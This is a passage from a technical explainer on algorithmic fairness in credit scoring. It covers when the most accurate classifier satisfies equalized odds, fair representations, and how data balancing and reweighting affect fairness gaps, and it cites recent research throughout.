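The group centred on 0 and 2 and the group centred on 5 and 7 meet these conditions. A green group centred on 10 and 14 with a standard deviation of 2 would also meet them, provided its base rate was also one half. The conditions on the means and standard deviations hold exactly when shifting and stretching one group's feature values gives the other group's distributions. According to the paper, the same conditions work for log-normal features, whose logarithms are normally distributed.

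To see why the conditions are sufficient, write a positive person's feature as μ₁ + σ₁R, where R has a standard normal distribution. Let d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and k = σ₁/σ₀. The logarithm of η/(1 − η) is then

½(k² − 1)R² + k²dR + ½k²d² − log k + log[π/(1 − π)].

This depends on the group only through d, k and the base rate. If these match, positives have the same score distribution in both groups. The same holds for negatives, by a similar formula.

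The "only if" part of the proposition needs a small correction. Its proof assumes that two such expressions with the same distribution must have equal coefficients of R. But R and −R have the same distribution, so changing the sign of d does not change the distribution of the score.

For example, suppose green defaulters are centred on 7 and green repayers on 5. The difference in means is then 2 for green applicants and −2 for blue ones, which violates the stated condition. Yet a group-aware lender can accept green applicants below 6 instead of above it. The rates are still 0.841 and 0.159, and the two groups' rates also match at every other cost ratio. The condition should therefore compare the sizes of the differences and ignore their signs. With this change, the three conditions are necessary and sufficient. A reversal like this could arise if the groups' records came from two credit agencies,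 one of which gave high numbers to safe borrowers and the other to risky ones.

Sharma and colleagues also cover several normally distributed features and more than two labels or groups. The condition on means then requires Σᵢ^(−1/2)(μᵢ − μⱼ) to be the same in every group, where μᵢ is the vector of feature means among people with label i and Σᵢ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The matrix Σᵢ^(1/2)Σⱼ⁻¹Σᵢ^(1/2) and the ratio between the shares of people with labels i and j must also be the same in every group.

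These conditions guarantee fairness, but a population can be ideal without them. Suppose two independent features each have variance 1 and both groups have the same base rate. Among blue applicants, repayers average 2 points more than defaulters on the first feature and the same on the second. Among green applicants, the 2-point difference is on the second feature instead. The scores still have the same distribution in both groups.

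An ideal distribution with equal base rates also gives demographic parity, because a classifier with equal error rates then accepts the same share of each group. Conversely, if demographic parity holds at every cost ratio, the score has the same overall distribution in both groups. Each group's average score is its base rate, so the base rates are equal, and calibration then implies that the score distributions among positives and among negatives also match. Equalized odds and demographic parity therefore have the same ideal distributions, except that only equalized odds holds when prediction is perfect and base rates differ.

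Reweighting records can equalise the base rates but doesn't change whether the means and standard deviations meet their conditions. Sharma and colleagues go further and search for the ideal distribution nearest to a given population.

### Every classifier on the features

A classifier that uses group membership can accept every blue applicant and reject every green one, whatever the population. A guarantee that every classifier is fair therefore only makes sense if it is limited to group-blind classifiers.

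A group-blind rule accepts everyone whose features lie in some region. If blue and green repayers have the same feature distribution, the region contains the same share of each. The same reasoning applies to defaulters, so if both distributions match, every group-blind rule satisfies equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves this for representations, which are transformed features that a data owner can share instead of the originals.

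To show that equal densities are also necessary, suppose that blue and green repayers have different densities. Take the region D where the green density is greater than the blue one, and accept exactly the people in D. The green true positive rate exceeds the blue one by

∫_D [p₁,green(x) − p₁,blue(x)] dx,

which is greater than zero. No other region produces a larger gap, because adding points outside D contributes nothing or a negative amount, and removing points from D loses a positive amount. The gap is therefore the total variation distance between the two densities. In the same way, the distance between the defaulters' densities is the largest gap in false positive rates that any rule can produce.

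In the population with centres at 0 and 2 and at 5 and 7, the region D is everything above 4.5. A rule that accepts everyone in this region has a true positive rate of 0.6% for blue applicants and 99.4% for green ones. The best group-aware rule is fair at every cost ratio. A lender who wants accuracy therefore has no reason to use the 4.5 cutoff, but it would let someone discriminate without recording anyone's group.

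The proof also suggests how to train a representation. A classifier with unequal true positive rates could be used to guess a repayer's group, so if the group is hard to guess from the representation, no classifier that uses it can have very different true positive rates for the two groups. With equal numbers of blue and green repayers, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) trains a second model, called an adversary, to predict the group from the representation and the true label. The paper proves that the performance of the best possible adversary limits the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates for any classifier on the representation. Zhao and colleagues instead train two adversaries, one for positives and one for negatives. Both methods'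 guarantees depend on having the best possible adversary, and a trained adversary that fails to predict the group may just be a weak model.

The densities must match for all the features together. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eight equally likely people, two for each combination of group and label, and two yes-or-no features. Each feature is "yes" for exactly one of the two people in every combination, so any classifier that uses only one of the features satisfies equalized odds. But the two features always agree in one group and never agree in the other, so a classifier that accepts people whose features agree accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

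### Equal densities and a group-aware rule

As the credit bands showed, equal class-conditional densities do not make the most accurate group-aware rule fair when base rates differ. The same happens with normal distributions. Suppose that in both groups the lender's number has mean 0 for defaulters and 2 for repayers, with standard deviation 1, but the base rates are 0.5 for blue and 0.2 for green. The most accurate rule requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1 for blue applicants and 4 for green ones, so the cutoffs are 1 and 1 + ½ log 4, or about 1.69.

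| | Base rate | Cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, group-aware | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| Green, group-aware | 0.2 | 1.69 | 0.621 | 0.045 |
| Both groups, best group-blind | 0.35 pooled | 1.31 | 0.755 | 0.095 |

The last row assumes that the groups are the same size. Any group-blind cutoff would satisfy equalized odds here, and the best one has an error rate of 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the group-aware rule.

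This group-blind rule is the most accurate for a lender who may not use group membership, and the same is true at every other cost ratio. It can be fair despite unequal base rates because the pooled score is not calibrated within groups. At the cutoff of 1.31, the pooled score is one half, but the true probability of repayment is 65% for a blue applicant and 32% for a green one. The argument that base rates must be equal doesn't apply when the same score corresponds to different repayment probabilities in different groups.

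If the base rates are equal as well as the densities, the group is independent of the features and the label together. The reason is that

P(X, Y | A) = P(Y | A) × P(X | Y, A),

and neither factor on the right depends on A. Knowing someone's group then adds nothing to what the features reveal about repayment, so the best group-aware rule and the best group-blind rule are the same. Every group-blind classifier satisfies equalized odds, demographic parity and equal group error rates, and has the same PPV in both groups. Equal densities alone cannot guarantee the last of these. As Lechner and colleagues point out, the rule that accepts everyone has a PPV equal to the base rate, so a guarantee of equal PPVs for every classifier requires equal base rates.

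### Representations for unknown tasks

Much of the interest in making every classifier fair comes from data owners who want to transform their data once and let others use it for many purposes. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) argue in *Fair Representation* that removing every trace of the group from the features is not enough, because features that reveal nothing about the group in the whole population may still reveal it among people with the same label. They call the opposite belief a common misunderstanding.

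As an extreme case, suppose the only feature is a yes-or-no one, and half of each group has the value "yes". Blue applicants with "yes" all repay and those with "no" all default, while the reverse is true for green applicants. The feature has the same distribution in both groups, and both base rates are one half, but a rule that accepts everyone with "yes" has a true positive rate of 100% for blue applicants and 0% for green ones.

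Shen and colleagues show that this can't happen if the representation also determines the label without using the group. Repayers then occupy one region of feature values and defaulters another. Since the features have the same distribution in both groups, they also have the same distribution within each region, so the class-conditional densities are equal. Both properties can hold only if the base rates are equal, because the repayers' region must contain the same share of each group. When base rates differ, the data owner can only achieve both properties approximately. Shen and colleagues prove bounds on seven measures of unfairness, and these bounds shrink steadily as a representation gets closer to having both properties.

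Lechner and colleagues distinguish between possible users of a representation. A malicious user may choose any classifier, so the representation must make all of them fair. A user who only wants accuracy will choose the most accurate classifier, so only that one needs to be fair.

Extra features can only give a malicious user more ways to discriminate, but for a user who wants accuracy, Lechner and colleagues prove that the same feature can make the result more or less fair depending on what other features are available. Suppose half of each group will repay and there are no features at first, so a group-blind lender has to treat everyone alike. If the lender then learns which blue applicants will repay, but nothing about green ones, all its errors will be in the green group. Learning the same about green applicants makes prediction perfect, and equalized odds holds again.

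No useful representation can protect against a malicious user on every population. Lechner and colleagues prove that any rule that accepts some people and rejects others badly violates demographic parity on a pool made up of people it accepts from one group and people it rejects from the other. They prove a similar result for equalized odds, except for rules that always match the true label or always contradict it. Less extreme differences between populations can also matter. Two jobs may require similar skills but attract quite different applicants, so a representation that is fair for one can be unfair for the other.

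Their main theorem shows that the problem remains even if the population is fixed and known. Suppose a data owner wants to use the same representation for two tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will move house within a year. The representation should allow perfect predictions for both tasks, and every classifier on it should satisfy equalized odds for both. The theorem shows that this is impossible unless the two groups have the same base rates for both repayment and moving.

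The proof uses each perfect predictor as a classifier for the other task. A malicious user could use the prediction of who will move to decide on loans. This rule satisfies equalized odds only if the share of movers among repayers is the same in both groups, and so is the share of movers among defaulters. Using the repayment predictor to decide who will move satisfies equalized odds only if the share of repayers is the same in both groups among movers, and also among people who stay. If all four combinations of repaying and moving occur, these conditions make the ratios between them the same in both groups, so each combination has the same proportion in both groups and the base rates for both tasks are equal.

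This argument uses two independence conditions, like the one that ruled out unequal base rates for the true score, but with a second label in place of the score. It has the same weakness, which is that some combinations may not occur. The theorem fails in one such case, when the two tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting who will repay and predicting who will default. A representation that contains only the label for the first task allows perfect predictions for both. A classifier that uses it can only accept everyone, accept nobody, follow the label, or follow its opposite, and all of these satisfy equalized odds for both tasks whatever the base rates. If each group contains both labels for each task, this is the only exception among pairs of different tasks.

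Opposite tasks are one task with its labels swapped, so the exception is of little use to a data owner who hopes to serve many purposes. Lechner and colleagues note that the published methods that achieve equalized odds through a representation use the task's true labels. To equalise the class-conditional densities, the owner must know which outcome later users will predict.

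## What balanced data does and does not guarantee

A lender that cannot change how features are distributed among repayers and defaulters can still change how many of each are in its data. It can collect more records from one group, copy existing records, or give some records more weight in training. People call the result "balanced data", a term with at least four different meanings.

| Kind of balance | What is equal | Best group-aware rule | Best group-blind rule |
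|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group sizes | Number of blue and green applicants | No change | Both groups count equally in the pooled score |
| Equal base rates | Share of each group that repays | Same likelihood-ratio threshold in both groups | Repayers and defaulters contain the same mix of groups, but the larger group counts for more |
| Balanced classes | Repayers and defaulters within each group | Threshold is 1 in both groups | Pooled threshold is 1, but the larger group counts for more |
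| Full balance | All four combinations of group and label | Threshold is 1 in both groups | All four combinations count equally |

(The economists' term "group-balanced" concerns error rates, not the make-up of the data.)

None of these alters the class-conditional densities. If the densities already match between groups, as with the credit bands, equal base rates are enough to make the best rule fair by every criterion used so far. Otherwise, even full balance guarantees very little.

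Equal base rates also remove the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows graphically that this conflict grows as base rates move apart.

### Equal group sizes

The best group-aware rule depends only on the scores within each group, so the sizes of the groups don't affect it. Group sizes still matter in practice because a lender with few records from a group will estimate that group's scores badly.

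Group sizes affect the best group-blind rule even with unlimited data. Suppose half of each group repays and the lender sees one number for each applicant. The number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for blue defaulters, 2 for blue repayers, 1 for green defaulters and 3 for green repayers. The best group-aware rule uses a cutoff of 1 for blue applicants and 2 for green ones, and it satisfies equalized odds. A group-blind lender must use one cutoff for everyone, and the best one depends on the proportion of blue to green applicants.

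| | Cutoff | Blue true positive rate | Green true positive rate | Blue false positive rate | Green false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of applicants are blue | 1.08 | 82% | 97% | 14% | 47% |
| Groups are the same size | 1.50 | 69% | 93% | 7% | 31% |

Equalising the group sizes widens the gap in true positive rates from 15 to 24 points and narrows the gap in false positive rates from 33 to 24. The population in the second row is fully balanced, yet the best group-blind rule is still far from equalized odds.

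Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* that adding members of a group raises the pooled score at exactly those feature values where that group's own score is higher than the other group's. Just above the cutoff of 1.08, green applicants are less likely to repay than blue applicants with the same number, so adding green applicants lowers the pooled score there and raises the cutoff.

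### Balancing only the labels

Some analysts balance the labels across the whole dataset without looking at groups, which can make the groups less equal. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives a case that corresponds to 300 positives, all in group 1, and 900 negatives, with 300 in group 1 and 600 in group 0. The groups are the same size. If an analyst triples the weight of the positives to match the negatives, group 1 makes up two thirds of the weighted data, and its base rate rises from 50% to 75% while group 0's stays at zero.

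### Error rates when classes are balanced

With balanced classes in a group, the group's error rate is

½(1 − TPR) + ½FPR = ½[1 − (TPR − FPR)],

so the most accurate rule is the one with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. If a rule accepts everyone whose features lie in a region R, this difference is

TPR − FPR = ∫_R [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] dx.

The integral is largest when R contains the points where p₁ exceeds p₀ and no points where p₀ exceeds p₁. Its largest value is the total variation distance between the two densities, here written δ. For the best group-aware rule, therefore,

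TPR − FPR = δ and error rate = ½(1 − δ).

This distance is between positives and negatives in the same group, whereas the distance that limited malicious users in the previous section was between blue and green applicants with the same label.

Among the blue applicants in the table of credit bands, the share of repayers exceeds the share of defaulters by 10 points in the middle band and by 40 in the high band, so δ is 0.5. This gives the error rate of 25% found earlier.

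Sharma and colleagues use the error-rate formula to show that when classes are balanced, equal distances give both groups the same error rate. Equalized odds requires equal distances, because if TPR and FPR match between groups, so does their difference. Therefore, if the features separate positives from negatives better in one group than in the other, the most accurate group-aware rule violates equalized odds.

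Even when the distance δ = TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, the most accurate rule may not be fair. On a plot of ROC curves, equal distances only put the two groups' best points on the same line of slope 1, and the points may be far apart on that line. With balanced classes, the share of a group accepted is ½(TPR + FPR), which equals TPR − δ/2. So when δ is the same in both groups, the gaps between them in true positive rate, false positive rate and acceptance rate are all the same size. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity then either all hold or all fail.

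They all hold if the densities are symmetric in a particular way. Suppose that within each group, some rearrangement of the feature values turns the positives' density into the negatives' density and vice versa. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, reflecting the number line about the midpoint between their centres does this. The rearrangement also swaps the accepted and rejected regions, apart from ties, so the rule wrongly accepts as large a share of negatives as it wrongly rejects of positives. With FPR = 1 − TPR, the formula above gives

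TPR = (1 + δ)/2 and FPR = (1 − δ)/2,

and groups with the same δ have the same rates. The normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 have δ = 0.683, which gives the rates of 0.841 and 0.159 found earlier.

### A fully balanced population that fails

Consider a population without this symmetry, with one yes-or-no feature and 100 people in each combination of group and label. In group 0, the feature is "yes" for all positives and 40% of negatives. In group 1, it is "yes" for 60% of positives and no negatives.

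| Group | Feature | Positive | Negative | Score | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 100 | 40 | 0.714 | Accept |
| 0 | No | 0 | 60 | 0 | Reject |
| 1 | Yes | 60 | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| 1 | No | 40 | 100 | 0.286 | Reject |

The distance δ is 0.6 in each group, so each has an error rate of 20%. But the true positive rate is 100% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and the false positive rate is 40% in group 0 and 0% in group 1, so both rates differ by 40 percentage points. The errors are all wrong acceptances in group 0 and all wrong rejections in group 1.

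The rule accepts everyone with "yes" and no one else, so it doesn't use group membership. It is the most accurate rule among both group-blind and group-aware rules. No other rule is equally accurate, because no score is exactly one half.

The average scores hide the problem. Positives in group 0 all score 0.714. In group 1, 60% of positives score 1 and the rest score 0.286, which also averages 0.714. Negatives average 0.286 in both groups. The scores meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, on calibration and on average scores. But these conditions don't restrict how the scores are spread around the averages, and the spread determines how many people fall on each side of a cutoff.

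### What reweighting does to the best rule

Analysts often balance data by weighting records. In a widely used method called reweighing, Kamiran and Calders give each record the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Every group in the weighted data then has the base rate of the whole population, P. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) instead weights each person by the number of people in their group divided by the number in that group with the same label. This balances the classes in each group and keeps the groups' relative sizes.

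| Lender's applicants | Kamiran and Calders's weight | FairBalance weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, repay | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Blue, default | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Green, repay | 1.19 | 2.67 |
| Green, default | 0.89 | 1.60 |

A model trained on weighted data learns the score of the weighted population. If positives in a group have weight w₁ and negatives w₀, the weighted score is w₁η / [w₁η + w₀(1 − η)]. This is at least one half when the true score η is at least w₀/(w₀ + w₁). Weighting therefore has the same effect on the best group-aware rule as moving each group's cutoff. With the FairBalance weights, the new cutoff is the group's base rate π, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, the likelihood-ratio cutoff is (1 − P)/P in every group.

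For the lender, P is 800/1,800 = 0.44, so Kamiran and Calders's weights lead to a threshold of 1.25 on the likelihood ratio. The middle band has a ratio of 1.33, so with either set of weights the lender accepts the middle and high bands in both groups. This is also the best group-blind rule, so it satisfies equalized odds, and it is the most accurate rule on the FairBalance-weighted population. Among the real applicants, however, it makes 30 more errors than the original optimum, so weighting has made accuracy and equalized odds compatible only on the weighted population.

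Balanced data produces equalized odds here because the class-conditional densities match. In the yes-or-no example, the data are already fully balanced, so both methods give every record the same weight and the gaps of 0.4 remain. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat reweighing as a first stage before changing the feature distributions.

### The conditions behind FairBalance

*FairBalance* presents equal weighted base rates as a necessary condition for equalized odds. The proof concerns average scores, not decisions. In one group, let c₁ and c₀ be the model's average scores for positives and negatives, and let W₁ and W₀ be the total weights of the two labels. Yu and colleagues assume that the model fits each group separately, so that its weighted errors add up to zero within each group:

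W₁(1 − c₁) = W₀c₀.

This is the equation behind Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, with weighted base rates instead of real ones. As in their theorem, if both averages are the same in every group, the weighted ratio of positives to negatives must also be the same.

The best rule's decisions can satisfy equalized odds even when the groups' base rates differ. This happens in the earlier example, where the ROC curves cross at (25%, 50%).

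FairBalance goes further and makes W₁ equal to W₀, so c₁ + c₀ = 1 in every group. Yu and colleagues call this a sufficient condition, but only for the weaker goal of a zero average odds difference, calculated from average scores. That difference is half the sum of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates, so it can be zero when neither gap is. For example, one group could have average scores of 0.9 and 0.1 while another has 0.6 and 0.4.

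The assumption about the fit can also fail. If a logistic regression has an intercept and an indicator for sex, its weighted errors add up to zero within each sex, provided the training doesn't penalise large coefficients. If it has separate indicators for sex and race, the errors add up to zero within each sex and each race, but not necessarily within combined groups such as white women or black men. Yu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the averaged measure wasn't exactly zero in the training data for three of their datasets.

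### How the weights performed

Yu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on eight datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 30 times. The table shows median test results for three of them: Adult (predicting high income), COMPAS, and a set of credit-card default records. Each gap is the largest difference between any two of four groups, defined by sex and race in Adult and COMPAS and by sex and age in the credit-card data.

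| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in positives' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Adult | Kamiran and Calders | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Adult | FairBalance | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS | Kamiran and Calders | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | FairBalance | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Credit-card default | None | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
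| Credit-card default | Kamiran and Calders | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit-card default | FairBalance | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

On COMPAS, FairBalance removed more than two thirds of the gap and lowered accuracy by one point. On Adult, it more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by four points. On the credit-card data, it quadrupled the gap and lowered accuracy by twelve points, even though the gap in average scores shrank as the theory predicts. Most people in that dataset pay their bills, so the ordinary model accepts nearly everyone, which leaves little room for true positive rates to differ between groups. FairBalance raises the cutoff from one half to roughly each group's base rate, so many more payers fall below it. Kamiran and Calders's weights keep the overall base rate and move the cutoffs much less, which is probably why they worked better there.

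The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks people regardless of the cutoff, fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 on Adult with FairBalance and did not change on the other two datasets. This fits the argument above that weights mostly move the cutoffs.

A smaller gap between groups can also come from treating one group worse. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested Kamiran and Calders's weights on 3,000 simulated datasets about a health condition. In one setting, the condition affected 13.5% of a minority that made up a fifth of the population, and 10% of the majority. Without weights, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of the cases in the minority and about 41% of those in the majority. With weights, the gap fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority.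 The minority's miss rate rose to 36.8%, which meant about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority.

Ionescu and colleagues explain that the weights shift each group's log-odds towards those of the overall base rate, which the majority largely determines. The minority's log-odds fell by 0.26. If the group with the higher base rate had been the majority, its log-odds would have fallen by only 0.07.

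Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so someone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have missed the change. Accuracy barely moves because the people who get different decisions have scores near one half, where either decision is wrong roughly equally often. The same pattern appeared with five other kinds of model, except that a decision tree had almost no gap before weighting, and the weights created a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction.

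### Adding artificial records

Instead of weighting records, an analyst can add artificial ones until all four combinations of group and label are equally common. Ma and colleagues show that with a perfect generator and unlimited data, this is equivalent to weighting. The resulting rule is the most accurate for a population with that balance, but a rule trained on the original data may be more accurate on the original population. With limited data, artificial records can work better than weights because they fill in sparse regions of the feature space.

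Their theorems concern group-blind rules and give conditions under which full balance narrows the gap in true positive rates. The main condition is that the disadvantaged group is over-represented among the positives just below the original cutoff, so that lowering the cutoff helps that group more. Without such a condition the gap can widen, as it did in the example with normal distributions when the group sizes became equal.

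In a simulation with 15 features and 9,000 training records, the gap in true positive rates between groups was 0.28 with the original data. Weighting the records to full balance reduced it to 0.24, and SMOTE, which creates artificial records between similar real ones, reduced it to 0.21. When Ma and colleagues let an algorithm choose how many records to add to each combination, the gap with SMOTE fell to 0.14, so exact balance was not the best choice even for fairness. On COMPAS data divided by sex, full balance also reduced the gap, and letting the algorithm choose reduced it further.

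A gap remains because full balance doesn't change the features of each combination of group and label. If the positives of the two groups have different chances of falling in the accepted region, more data will make the estimate of the gap more accurate but won't remove the gap.

### Why the cause of the imbalance matters

Schrouff and colleagues study the same weights as Kamiran and Calders, under the name joint balancing. These weights remove a model's dependence on the group in some cases but not others, depending on how the features, label and group come to be related.

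Balancing works best when the label causes the useful features and the group affects only other features. In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as small or large, and the researchers added red or blue noise to each image. The colour represented the group and was strongly correlated with the size of the digit in the training data. A model trained on these data used the colour, and its equalized-odds gap was 0.54 on test images where colour and size were unrelated. After balancing, the colour no longer helped to predict the size, and the gap fell to 0.02.

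Balancing cannot produce the same result when a feature depends on the label and the group together. Schrouff and colleagues give an example that we adapt to lending. Suppose a credit agency marks a file "good" if the applicant will repay, but also marks every file in group 1 "good" because it has no default records for that group. There are 100 people in each combination of group and label.

All 200 people in group 1 have good files, as do the 100 repayers in group 0. Of these 300 people, 200 repay, so the group-blind score for a good file is 2/3. The score for any other file is 0. The average score is 2/3 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0, even though the population is fully balanced. The best group-blind rule accepts everyone with a good file. It accepts every repayer in both groups, but its false positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

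A group-aware lender can't fix this either. The file predicts repayment perfectly in group 0, so δ is 1 there, but it has no predictive value in group 1, where δ is 0. Because these distances differ, the most accurate rule can't satisfy equalized odds. The lender needs a better source of information about group 1, which no set of weights can provide.

Balancing can also fail when another factor affects the features and is correlated with both the label and the group. One version of the digit experiment included such a factor, a green cross whose position varied, and a gap of 0.09 remained after balancing.

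When the features cause the label, balancing can create a new dependence. Suppose the quality of a product review determines whether readers rate it helpful, and a marker in the text is correlated with the ratings but at first independent of quality. To make the marker independent of the ratings, the analyst must give some combinations of marker and rating more weight. Because ratings depend on quality, this makes quality related to the marker. Schrouff and colleagues found this problem in Amazon reviews with artificial markers added. Balancing reduced the gap, but when they also penalised predictions that depended on the marker, models trained on the original data were more accurate than those trained on the balanced data.

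The causal structure of real data is often unknown. In a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the women and 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing the data reduced the equalized-odds gap in predicting hair colour from 0.24 to 0.13, and training first on a large general collection of images made little further difference. From this and other tests, Schrouff and colleagues infer that some other attribute of the photographs is probably involved.

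### Collecting more data from one group

New records can improve a model in ways that reweighting existing records can't, because they add information. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), models trained on three collections of face photographs classified people as women or men. A model trained on the UTKFace collection correctly classified 83% of white women but only 55% of black women. With a demographically balanced collection, the rates were 79% and 72%, and overall accuracy was slightly lower. But the collections contain different photographs, so their demographic make-up may not account for the whole change.

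Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, isolated the effect of group shares by keeping the number of training records fixed. They took models already trained on a general sample and trained them further on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The effects varied widely. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether or not its further training included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source.

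The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor than the usual explanations of which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Groups that were rare in the earlier training data, groups on which the model did badly, and groups with very uneven labels did not consistently gain. Alloula and colleagues prove that if people with the same label have nearly the same distribution of representations in both groups, changing the groups' shares while retraining only the last layer can't greatly change the difference in accuracy between them. An analyst can measure the distance between groups before paying for new data.

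## Checking the conditions on real data, and why they usually fail

A real lender has to estimate the scores from a limited number of records. It can still check whether its most accurate rule is fair, in four steps:

1. Fit a model that uses both the features and the group, then score people whose records played no part in the fitting.
2. Check calibration within each group. Among blue applicants with scores near 0.7, about 70% should have repaid, and likewise among green ones. If the shares are off in one group, correct that group's scores.
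3. Calculate each group's true and false positive rates from the scores.
4. Work out the margin of error on the difference between the groups, and compare the result with the largest difference the lender would tolerate.

### Calculating the rates from scores alone

The third step doesn't use the recorded outcomes. Let cᵢ be the score of person i, and add up over everyone in group a:

TPRₐ = Σ cᵢ · 1(cᵢ ≥ ½) / Σ cᵢ

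FPRₐ = Σ (1 − cᵢ) · 1(cᵢ ≥ ½) / Σ (1 − cᵢ).

A person with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a repayer and 0.3 of a defaulter. Here are the formulas applied to eight applicants from each group.

| | Scores of accepted applicants | Scores of rejected applicants | Expected repayers | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 | 3.0/4 = 75% | 1.0/4 = 25% |
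| Green | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 1.5/3 = 50% | 0.5/5 = 10% |

The two groups' true positive rates differ by 25 points and their false positive rates by 15 points. The expected error rate, the average of min(c, 1 − c), is 25% in both groups.

To check a group-blind rule, the lender accepts people whose pooled score is at least one half, but still calculates the sums from each group's own scores.

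### The margin of error

Let dᵢ be 1 if the rule accepts person i and 0 if it doesn't. The standard error of a group's true positive rate is approximately

√[Σ cᵢ²(dᵢ − TPR)²] / Σ cᵢ.

This gives 14 points for the blue applicants and 21 for the green ones, so the standard error of the gap is √(14² + 21²), or about 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −25 to 75 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 800 applicants in each group and the same mix of scores, it would run from 20 to 30 points. The false positive rate has the same formula with 1 − cᵢ in place of cᵢ.

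The lender could instead count how many actual repayers the rule accepted. Counting works for any rule and doesn't require calibrated scores, but it is noisier because each outcome is partly luck. With eight applicants per group, the standard error of the gap would be about 36 points instead of 25. Doing both makes sense because a large difference between the two estimates suggests that the scores are wrong.

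The formula treats the scores as correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the model. To include that uncertainty, the lender can draw many random samples with replacement from its records, refit the model on each, and see how much the gap varies.

A small enough sample will give an interval that includes zero even when the groups differ, so such an interval doesn't show that they are equal. No sample can confirm exact equality, so the lender should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, and conclude that the rule is fair only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. Even when the groups are equal, the estimated gap will usually not be zero. If the standard error is 5 points, the estimated gap will average about 4 points in one direction or the other.

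### The estimator of Sharma and colleagues

In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma and colleagues turn this kind of check into an algorithm for equal opportunity and demographic parity. "Soft labels" are scores used in place of yes-or-no outcomes. The algorithm takes only the scores and groups, and first calculates the gap at a cutoff of one half. If the gap is within a chosen tolerance, it stops and returns "No-Tradeoff". Otherwise, it searches for pairs of cutoffs that narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy. It doesn't estimate false positive rates, so checking equalized odds also requires the second formula above.

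The algorithm uses one part of the data to estimate base rates and cutoffs and another to estimate errors and gaps. Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, under these assumptions:

- The scores are the true probabilities.
- No score strictly between 0 and 1 belongs to a sizeable share of a group.
- Each group includes some people with scores of at least one half.
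- The density of scores has an upper limit in each group, so a small shift in a cutoff changes the decision for only a few people.

The credit bands violate the second and fourth assumptions. All 270 green applicants in the middle band have a score of 0.44. A lender who estimated that score from 100 of them would have about a 15% chance of getting 0.5 or more. In that case, the lender would accept the whole band, and the green true positive rate would rise from 50% to 90%.

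Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known scores, on photographs and on the Adult data. About 50 people had labelled each photograph, and the average of their answers served as the score. No standard fairness dataset comes with scores like these, so the researchers used one way of dividing the photographs as the label and another as the group. For Adult, the scores came from a logistic regression.

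In all three cases, the estimated curve had a lower error at each level of unfairness than the classifiers from three of the four comparison methods. The fourth, MIFPO, often had a lower error than the curve under demographic parity, but Sharma and colleagues say it estimates something other than the best achievable trade-off. Their curve also varied least over five runs. The Adult result is the weakest of the three because the guarantees assume true scores, which a logistic regression only approximates. An overconfident model would make the lowest possible error look smaller than it is.

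### Ways to misread the result

**Poor calibration can create a false gap or hide a real one.** Suppose a model gives half of the blue group a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The formula gives a true positive rate of 90%, but the actual rate is 70%. If the green scores are correctly 0.7 and 0.3, the lender calculates a 20-point gap between two identical groups.

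A score can be calibrated across the whole population without being calibrated within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, plot reoffending in Broward County, Florida, against COMPAS scores, which ignore sex. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A classifier that predicts reoffending for everyone with this score is therefore wrong about most of the women.

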